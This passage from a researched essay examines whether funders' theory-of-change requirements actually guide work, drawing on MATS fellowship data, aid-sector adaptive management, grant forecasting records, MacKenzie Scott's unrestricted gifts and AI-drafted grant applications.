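| 8 | 98 to 100 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| 9 | 86 to 87 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Even the largest correlation, 0.23, is weak. In a group of 72 people, chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero about one time in 20. The decline from cohort to cohort may also be chance. The analysis calls the correlations with publications modest but generally positive, which is generous for figures this close to zero.

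A funder who read the plans would therefore have learned little about which fellows would impress their mentors or publish. This doesn't show whether writing the plans helped the fellows. The marks also covered the whole plan, so marks for the theory of change alone might have predicted more or less than the total did. Members of the ninth cohort had had only months to publish. And a fellow who thinks hard about what would reduce the danger may choose a topic that is more useful but harder to publish on.

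Other measures did no better. MATS (2026), an overview of the same set of analyses, found that a commercial coding test predicted which applicants were admitted but not how mentors later rated them. Mentors' ratings of different qualities mostly reflected one overall impression, so they may be too coarse for any document to predict.

The analysis advises MATS to keep the plan as a "forcing function", something that makes people face a question they would otherwise put off. This is a claim that the plan works as a planning tool. To test it, MATS would have to compare fellows who wrote a plan with similar fellows who didn't, or ask the fellows who wrote one what they changed while writing it.

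By 2026 MATS was also using something it called a theory of change to choose applicants. Applicants ranked various AI risks and received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their order matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* examined the scores of 2,199 applicants. In the top-scoring fifth, 15.1 percent of applicants made at least one mentor team's list of preferred candidates, compared with 3.8 percent in the bottom fifth. Most of this difference arose in the earlier screening stages, so it doesn't show that mentors cared much about how applicants ranked the risks.

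The score was useful for selection, but it measured agreement rather than reasoning. An applicant who had learned the conventional order would score higher than one with an unusual but well-argued view of the risks. The analysis recommends keeping the question as an inexpensive and effective screen. The question may well identify people who have read about the field, but it is a poor way to find people who might notice that the field has its priorities wrong.

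### What MATS did with its own theory

In its published theory of change, MATS expects to reduce the danger from AI by bringing more capable people into safety research through placements with experienced mentors. MATS considers mentors' time the limiting factor, and concludes that it should filter applicants strictly, even at the risk of turning away good ones.

Staff published disappointing results along with flattering ones in the retrospectives, so readers can compare parts of this theory with what the programme did. Part of the theory was that scholars need broad knowledge of the field. In summer 2023 MATS provided this through an existing course with four group discussions. About a quarter of scholars attended none of them, and only 15 percent attended all four. For the next cohort, staff replaced the course with seven weekly discussions of their own, citing scholars' feedback and lack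 of time. The median scholar attended four, and just over half of scholars wanted fewer. So MATS decided to make the discussions optional and rewrite the readings.

These corrections are small, but they are some evidence against the view that theories of change are a ritual. Twice in about a year, staff found that the activity wasn't serving the aim, so they changed the activity and kept the aim.

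After the winter of 2023–24, MATS planned to give the coding test to many more applicants, as part of the strict filtering in its theory of change. By 2026, three cohorts of data showed no relation between scores and mentors' ratings, and the overview recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight, which MATS had already begun to do. The data are weaker evidence against the test than they seem, because mentors rate only the people who got in. If most of those people scored well, the remaining differences in scores would predict little even if the test had kept out weak programmers. Still, MATS did check an assumption in its theory and begin to act on the result.

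Money, as well as mentors' time, limited how many scholars MATS could take. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS couldn't afford as many scholars as its mentors wanted. It cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30 after former scholars said they would have come for less, and this made room for about 18 more people. A year later, 87 prospective mentors applied, and together they wanted 223 scholars, for a cohort of about 80. MATS clearly had enough willing mentors, though excellent ones may still have been scarce.

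More recently, MATS has shifted its attention to another shortage, a lack of people who could start or manage organisations. *Founding and Field-Building* announces a new track for such people, on the grounds that the field has more promising ideas than people to lead them and more money than it can use. MATS also followed through on a plan to support work on AI governance. It expected at least two technical governance mentors for summer 2024, and by 2026 applicants could choose a policy and strategy track or a technical governance track.

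Funders may have prompted some of this. Rocket and colleagues write that the programme's funding depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about its mentors. They also planned to choose fewer mentors in mechanistic interpretability, which had featured in 37 percent of scholars' talks. They said this was to balance the programme, and did not claim that interpretability had failed. The page for the new track suggests that applicants look for ideas in Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical research, among other places. The published record doesn't show whether funders persuaded the programme or the other way round.

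ERA, a fellowship for research on existential risks, says in its published theory of change that it will not have succeeded if it only supplies training and infrastructure. Fellows must also be free to develop their own research ideas. This standard is specific enough that anyone could check it by asking former fellows who chose their research questions. The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, closed because it ran out of money, so its closure doesn't show whether its staff would have changed course if they had found a mistake in their theory.

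### The five tests applied

In the table, "supported" means that there is evidence the theory guided the work, and "contradicted" means that there is evidence it didn't.

| Test | Interpretability researchers | MATS scholars' research plans | MATS's own theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Contradicted: Nanda's list and the 2025 document both followed the work | Contradicted: due halfway through, after scholars had projects | Unknown |
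| Authorship | Supported: researchers wrote their own | Supported, though mentors chose some projects | Supported: staff set it out in their retrospectives |
| Consultation | Unknown | Unknown: reuse in grant applications doesn't count | Unknown: staff cited it to defend strict admissions, perhaps afterwards |
| Revision | Supported: no funder required the 2025 change | Unknown | Unknown: priorities changed, but funders may have prompted it |
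| Consequence | Supported: the Google DeepMind team changed its methods after losing confidence in a shared assumption | Unknown | Supported: staff replaced a course and began to drop a test |

AI safety groups do worst on the test of timing, but timing matters less here than it would in the police district. Nobody would pay to train 200 officers just to see whether the idea was any good, but a researcher may have to work on a problem for months before she knows enough to say what solving it would achieve, so the test of consequence is fairer for research.

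The good results in the interpretability column come mainly from one team that chose to announce its change of mind. Teams that continue with a failing approach seldom publish a post about it. The MATS column has a similar weakness, because MATS staff wrote the retrospectives and thanked their donors at the end.

MATS could fill in most of the middle column from its own files. Each scholar submitted a research plan and, a few weeks later, gave a ten-minute talk on the research. Comparing the two would show how many scholars departed from their plans, and short interviews with those scholars could establish whether they did so because a step in the theory had failed or because they had found a more interesting result.

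## Which changes to the requirement make the document guide the work?

Funders decide what the form asks, when it is due and what happens to a grantee who admits the plan was wrong. Reformers have proposed changing each of these, and some would abolish the document or have someone else write it. Funders have tried several of these ideas, but seldom in a way that could show whether the document began to guide the work.

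### Letting grantees rewrite the plan

The partner in Central America felt bound to put up a building for a failing business because it was afraid to depart from its logframe. Valters wanted funders to remove that fear. In 2015 he proposed four principles for theories of change: focus on the process, put learning first, let local people lead, and treat the theory as a compass instead of a map.

Putting learning first is probably the most demanding change for a funder. In an ordinary grant report, the organisation explains whether it did what it said it would do. Valters preferred to ask whether it had acted as effectively as possible, and suggested holding programmes accountable for what they had learned and how they had adapted. In the police district, a trainer who discovered after the third course that station commanders were the real obstacle would get credit for finding out. This proposal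 addresses the tests of revision and consequence.

Valters gives several examples of funders that allowed changes. A DFID governance programme in Nigeria went through at least a dozen working versions of its logframe. Under a partnership with the Australian government, The Asia Foundation held regular "strategy testing" sessions, in which staff reviewed recent events, decisions and obstacles and then reconsidered their theories. Valters also advises organisations to keep their old versions, which would make the revision test much easier for an outsider to apply.

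A dozen versions show that staff used their freedom to revise, but not that the revisions improved the work. Other rules can take away that freedom. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, DFID approved a programme to raise poor people's incomes and deliberately left the mix of activities open. An annual review found that staff struggled to work this way, partly because pressure to show value for money favoured spending on tasks chosen in advance. Hivos, a development organisation, promoted theories of change, and its staff used them to rethink assumptions and improve programmes until growing demands from its own donors limited its flexibility.

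Aid workers call the wider practice adaptive management, which means changing a programme as staff learn about its effects and its surroundings. Christie and Green (2019), in *The Case for an Adaptive Approach to Empowerment and Accountability Programming*, compared three DFID-funded governance programmes in Myanmar, Nigeria and Tanzania. They asked whether the approach had produced results and answered with a conditional yes. For example, the Myanmar programme contributed to a new law on freshwater fisheries, and the Tanzanian one adjusted to a political shock that a more rigid programme might not have survived.

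But good results from an adaptive programme don't show that adapting produced them. Christie and Green point out that proving this means showing the results were better than they would have been if the programme hadn't changed course. That was difficult because the programmes' formal results frameworks hardly recorded how staff had adapted. The study relied on documents, interviews and short visits, and had no similar programmes that kept to their original plans for comparison. British aid paid for both the programmes and the research, and Christie was also leading DFID's evaluation of the Tanzanian programme.

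The larger literature has similar weaknesses. Tom Aston, who reviewed it for an Oxfam blog, mentions a collection of 112 documents on adaptive programmes from 2006 to 2022. He thinks the case for the approach is defensible and that the quality of the studies has improved. But he worries that the British aid ministry commissioned too many of the studies about itself, that too much of the evidence comes from Nigeria, and that few writers describe failures. He wants to see cases where adapting averted a failure, with an estimate of the money saved. Such cases would also be the best evidence on the test of consequence.

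Adaptive management is demanding. Christie and Green doubt that a few workshops can turn staff who are used to following a blueprint into people who take risks and read local politics well. Donors and programme staff also have to trust one another, and a political shock or a change of leadership can quickly send a donor back to command and control. Christie and Green warn that the vocabulary spreads much faster than the practice. A programme can fill its reports with talk of adaptation without changing how it works, which would make revision a ritual too.

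ODI, the London think tank that published Valters's principles, acknowledges that sceptics inside large agencies can see adaptive management as an excuse for "making things up as you go along". A simple safeguard is for the funder to ask for a reason whenever the plan changes. Oxford Policy Management's *Evidence-led adaptive programming* lists accountability for justifying adaptations among the factors that helped a programme called MUVA. The police trainers could keep a log with one line for each change. A donor could check an entry like "We moved the sixth course to station commanders, because 14 of 20 officers said their commanders count arrests" with a phone call, but "We refined our approach" would be too vague to check.

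### Explaining each link well enough to test it

Freedom to revise a theory of change is of little use if staff have no way to tell that they should. The Timorese theory had this weakness because almost any result was compatible with it. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, argues in a blog post that theories of change have lost their theory, and that listing an assumption is not the same as explaining why it should hold.

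The post illustrates this with an adult literacy programme. A typical plan assumes that adults will come to classes, learn to read and then find better-paid jobs. To replace these assumptions with theory, the planners would have to work out whether classes are worth an adult's time, how adults learn to read, and whether local employers want more literate workers. They would also have to ask whether a large number of newly literate people would push wages down. Each explanation leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false.

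In one case, this kind of questioning led to proposed changes in a programme. The post's author was helping to evaluate a television soap opera meant to discourage violent extremism. Its makers expected viewers to dislike the villains and behave better as a result. The evaluators found no support for this in economics or political science, so they turned to psychology. Social learning theory, which has experimental support, predicts that people copy both the good and the bad behaviour they see. The evaluators suggested changing the story to show more of the behaviour that viewers were supposed to imitate. The post does not report whether the makers followed the advice.

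Farmer field schools show the risk of leaving a link in a theory of change unexamined. These programmes teach farmers better methods, and their supporters called them cost-effective partly because they expected farmers to pass the lessons on to their neighbours. An economist might have asked why farmers would give away an advantage to competitors. Organisations had already copied the programme in many countries when a 3ie review found that the farmers who attended benefited, but found no evidence that their neighbours did.

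Testable links address the test of consequence, since staff can't respond to a failure they never notice. The proposal also addresses timing if planners work out the theory before choosing activities. The evidence is thin, though, because an advocate chose both examples and neither compares programmes with and without such theories. The method also requires knowledge from several disciplines, so a small nonprofit would probably have to hire someone and could end up with a document its staff don't understand.

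3ie's requirement sometimes comes too late to affect the design. 3ie asks evaluators for a detailed theory of change, although they usually can't change the programme. The post concedes that the responsibility isn't really the evaluators', but defends the requirement because it helps later programmes learn from the evaluation. That benefit depends on other people running similar programmes. A group working on a danger that nobody has yet faced has fewer earlier results to draw on.

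### Adding dates and probabilities

A link becomes testable when someone forecasts what should happen, by when and with what probability. Open Philanthropy's staff have long made forecasts about their grants. Each grant's internal write-up included an optional section for predictions, such as a 70 percent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date.

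Prieto (2022) published the results up to March 2022 in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. A 70 percent prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, compared with the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 50 percent to every question.

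Their probabilities were mostly realistic. The main exception was events they had called more than 90 percent likely, which happened only slightly more than half the time, but that group contained just eight scored predictions. The larger weakness was that staff couldn't tell very well which events would happen. The published figures imply that perfectly realistic probabilities would have improved the score only to about 0.213. Prieto notes that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and he was unsure whether more time would be worthwhile.

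GiveWell, which researches and recommends grants to health and poverty programmes, later did a similar exercise. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers forecasts that GiveWell's researchers made between 2021 and 2023.

| | Open Philanthropy | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made | 2,850 | 660 |
| Forecasts with a scored result | 743 | 198 |
| Main error | Too confident above 90 percent | Slightly too optimistic about likely events and too pessimistic about unlikely ones |
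| Where staff recorded them | Internal write-ups | Public grant pages |

Neither set of results is a fair sample of all the forecasts. At Open Philanthropy, 1,345 predictions had come due, but staff had not yet scored 487 of them. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could have decided unclear cases in her own favor.

GiveWell found that a forecast needs more than a date to be useful. In January 2022, its researchers gave a 60 percent chance that, by April 2023, they would estimate a water programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then, they didn't have enough new data to update the estimate. GiveWell concluded that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines, and planned to train its researchers and repeat the analysis every year.

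Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, says its grantmakers still often make predictions about grants to test and refine their judgement. The Forecasting Fund it closed in 2026 supported forecasting outside the organisation and did not affect whether its own staff made predictions.

These forecasts can improve a funder's decisions without changing what a grantee does. The grantee may never see them. Many of the published examples concern hiring, milestones or whether the funder will want to renew the grant, and a team can hire every analyst on schedule even if its theory of change is wrong.

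For forecasts to affect the work, the grantee would have to make them, attach them to the links in its theory and decide in advance how to respond to the results. The police trainers might give a 70 percent chance that at least 100 of the 200 officers will mediate a quarrel by June. They could add that if fewer than 50 have done so, they will interview officers before running another course. This would address the test of consequence directly and take perhaps an hour.

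However, the trainers would have a reason to exaggerate if the forecast affected their chances of a grant. Suppose they privately believe the chance is 60 percent. If they report 60 percent, their expected Brier score is 0.24. If they report 90 percent, it rises to 0.33, because a miss then scores 0.81 instead of 0.36. That is a small penalty if the higher number wins them the grant. A funder could avoid this by asking for the forecasts after approving the grant. The trainers would then be more likely to forecast honestly, because their answers could no longer affect the funding decision.

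### Giving money without asking for a document

Some donors have gone further and dropped most of the paperwork. Since 2020 the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has given billions of dollars to nonprofits, mostly without requiring applications, restricting spending or asking for more than minimal reports. Her advisers research organisations quietly, and many recipients learn of the gift only when it arrives.

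The Center for Effective Philanthropy studied these gifts for three years. For *Breaking the Mold*, Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) surveyed 813 leaders of recipient organisations, 43 percent of those they approached. The median gift was $5 million, or 77 percent of the organisation's budget in the previous year. In *After Three Years of Study*, Buteau (2025) summarises the results as greater financial strength, documented programme results and less burnout among leaders. According to IDR's *The long term effects of trust based philanthropy*, about 70 percent of leaders said they were tracking their programmes' impact with surveys, performance data and other feedback.

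If that is accurate, many organisations check their work without this donor requiring it, though other funders may require it. The leaders were describing their own success one to four years after a very welcome gift. The center also received $10 million from Scott, but other donors paid for the study.

Tax returns provide evidence that doesn't depend on leaders' opinions. Walsh (2025), in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, matched each of 567 recipients to four financially similar nonprofits that had received no gift, and compared how their finances changed. The gifts averaged $8.4 million. Within two years, recipients had attracted further donations worth 64 percent of the average gift and increased their spending by more than the gift itself.

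The nonprofits passed on 26 percent of the new spending as grants to other organisations and individuals, and spent the rest in much the same proportions as before. If donors' restrictions had been forcing them into work they thought second best, you might expect a larger shift once the money came without conditions. But tax returns use broad categories, so they may not show a change in the work itself. If the police trainers stopped running courses for officers and began working with commanders, they would still report salaries, travel and rent.

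Walsh also found that, relative to the comparison group, pay rose by 9 percent for chief executives and by 13.6 percent for the next four highest-paid people. Other employees' pay rose by 5.8 percent. She sees the larger increases at the top as a possible sign that managers were benefiting themselves, but acknowledges that higher pay may have improved the work or helped keep good staff.

Both studies describe what happened after organisations received a great deal of money, so neither can separate the effect of dropping the paperwork from the effect of the money. Doing so would require comparing Scott's gifts with equally large grants that came with the usual conditions. The studies also don't measure whether recipients had theories of change or used them.

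If a donor doesn't require a document, no organisation will write one as a ritual for that donor. But there is then nothing to apply the five tests to, and an organisation that would have benefited from writing a theory may never do it. Faustino in the Philippines found theories of change useful only after donors had made them fashionable. Donors who give this way must also do the research themselves. Scott's advisers look for stable finances, several years of results and experienced leaders, so a new group has little chance of being noticed. When Scott used an open call to reach organisations in 2023, applicants had to go through several steps.

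A donor who still wants to read a plan could ask for whatever plan the organisation already uses. An NGO that now translates its real plan into the donor's format would no longer have to keep two versions, and the donor would see the one that staff work from. But a manager with 50 grants would have to read 50 different formats.

### Having strategists design the projects

In *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Effective Altruism Forum, July 2026), Sophie Kim proposes that applicants should no longer be responsible for the theory of change. Currently, AI safety applicants have to work out what the field needs, design a project to meet that need and show that they can run it. Kim thinks few people are good at all three. Those who best understand what is missing usually have important jobs already and don't want to leave them to start an organisation.

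Under the proposal, strategists would decide what the field needs and others would turn those needs into detailed plans. The funder would publish the plans, and applicants would compete to carry them out. Reviewers would only have to judge whether an applicant could run a given project. Kim also wants large funders to hire full-time strategists to decide how AI safety could succeed and which projects that would require.

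Two organisations already do part of this. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for each idea, and helps find funding and a project leader. Atlas Computing wants to employ full-time strategists to find problems that nobody is responsible for. Kim offers both as models but does not report how any resulting projects turned out. Coefficient Giving has taken a smaller step with Project Tailwind, a call for founders to build institutions for neglected AI safety problems.

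The applicant's theory of change would become just a work plan. The larger theory would exist before anyone hired a team, so it would pass the test of timing. It would fail the test of authorship by design, since the people doing the work would not have written it. Authorship is the weakest of the tests, but it matters here because a team that discovers a broken link in the theory would need to know whether it may change the plan or has to ask the strategist. In the Indian farming project, outsiders designed the theory and field staff learned to satisfy its targets.

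Funders could reduce this danger by letting the team spend its first month revising the plan and by keeping the strategist available to discuss later changes, though that would take up the time of people who are already scarce.

Other objections are that people may work harder on an idea of their own, and that a written plan can't convey everything its author knows. If a few strategists with similar views design most projects, one mistaken assumption could spread through the whole field, whereas separate applicants might make different mistakes. A commenter on the post doubted that judging people would be the easy part. He thought references were unreliable and would rather give small sums to many projects, or pay for good work afterward.

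If funders paid for work after it was done, groups would not need a persuasive theory. But a group without savings would have to find money to live on in the meantime, and a funder would still have to decide whether a piece of research had made a catastrophe less likely.

### When a language model writes the application

A language model can now draft a fluent theory of change in a minute or two from little more than a project description and the funder's published priorities. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, responded to AI-drafted applications by limiting each lead researcher to six applications a year and announcing that they would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. The cap limits how many applications reviewers have to read. The originality rule is harder to enforce, because applicants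 can put an AI's argument into their own words.

Easier drafting makes the document less useful for selecting applicants because, like the template in the screening example, it lets weak applicants write convincingly. It may also correct an old unfairness, since an able applicant who writes poor English or has never seen a successful proposal can now explain a good plan as well as an insider can. Selection becomes harder especially for funders who had been rewarding polished writing, and less so for those who check the facts behind the argument.

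Whether a language model helps with planning depends on how a team uses it. Many logframe users valued the form because filling it in made them think, and a team that has a model fill it in loses that benefit. A team could instead write its own theory and ask the model to find the weakest link. The NeurIPS checklist trial suggests that criticism from a model can be useful.

The other reforms vary in how easily applicants could satisfy them with machine-written text. A language model can easily write plausible explanations for every link, invent cautious-looking probabilities and produce a log of adaptations that never took place. Competitions for ideas are vulnerable too, since a $1,000 bounty is a good return on a few minutes' work. Scott's method is less vulnerable because her advisers don't rely on a proposal.

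Talking to applicants would help, but a half-hour call with each of 100 applicants takes 50 hours, and Zvi gave even promising organisations no more than an hour. A funder could instead make a small first grant and see what the team does with it. The police donor might pay for two courses, ask the trainers what they had learned and what they would now do differently, then ring a few of the stations to check.
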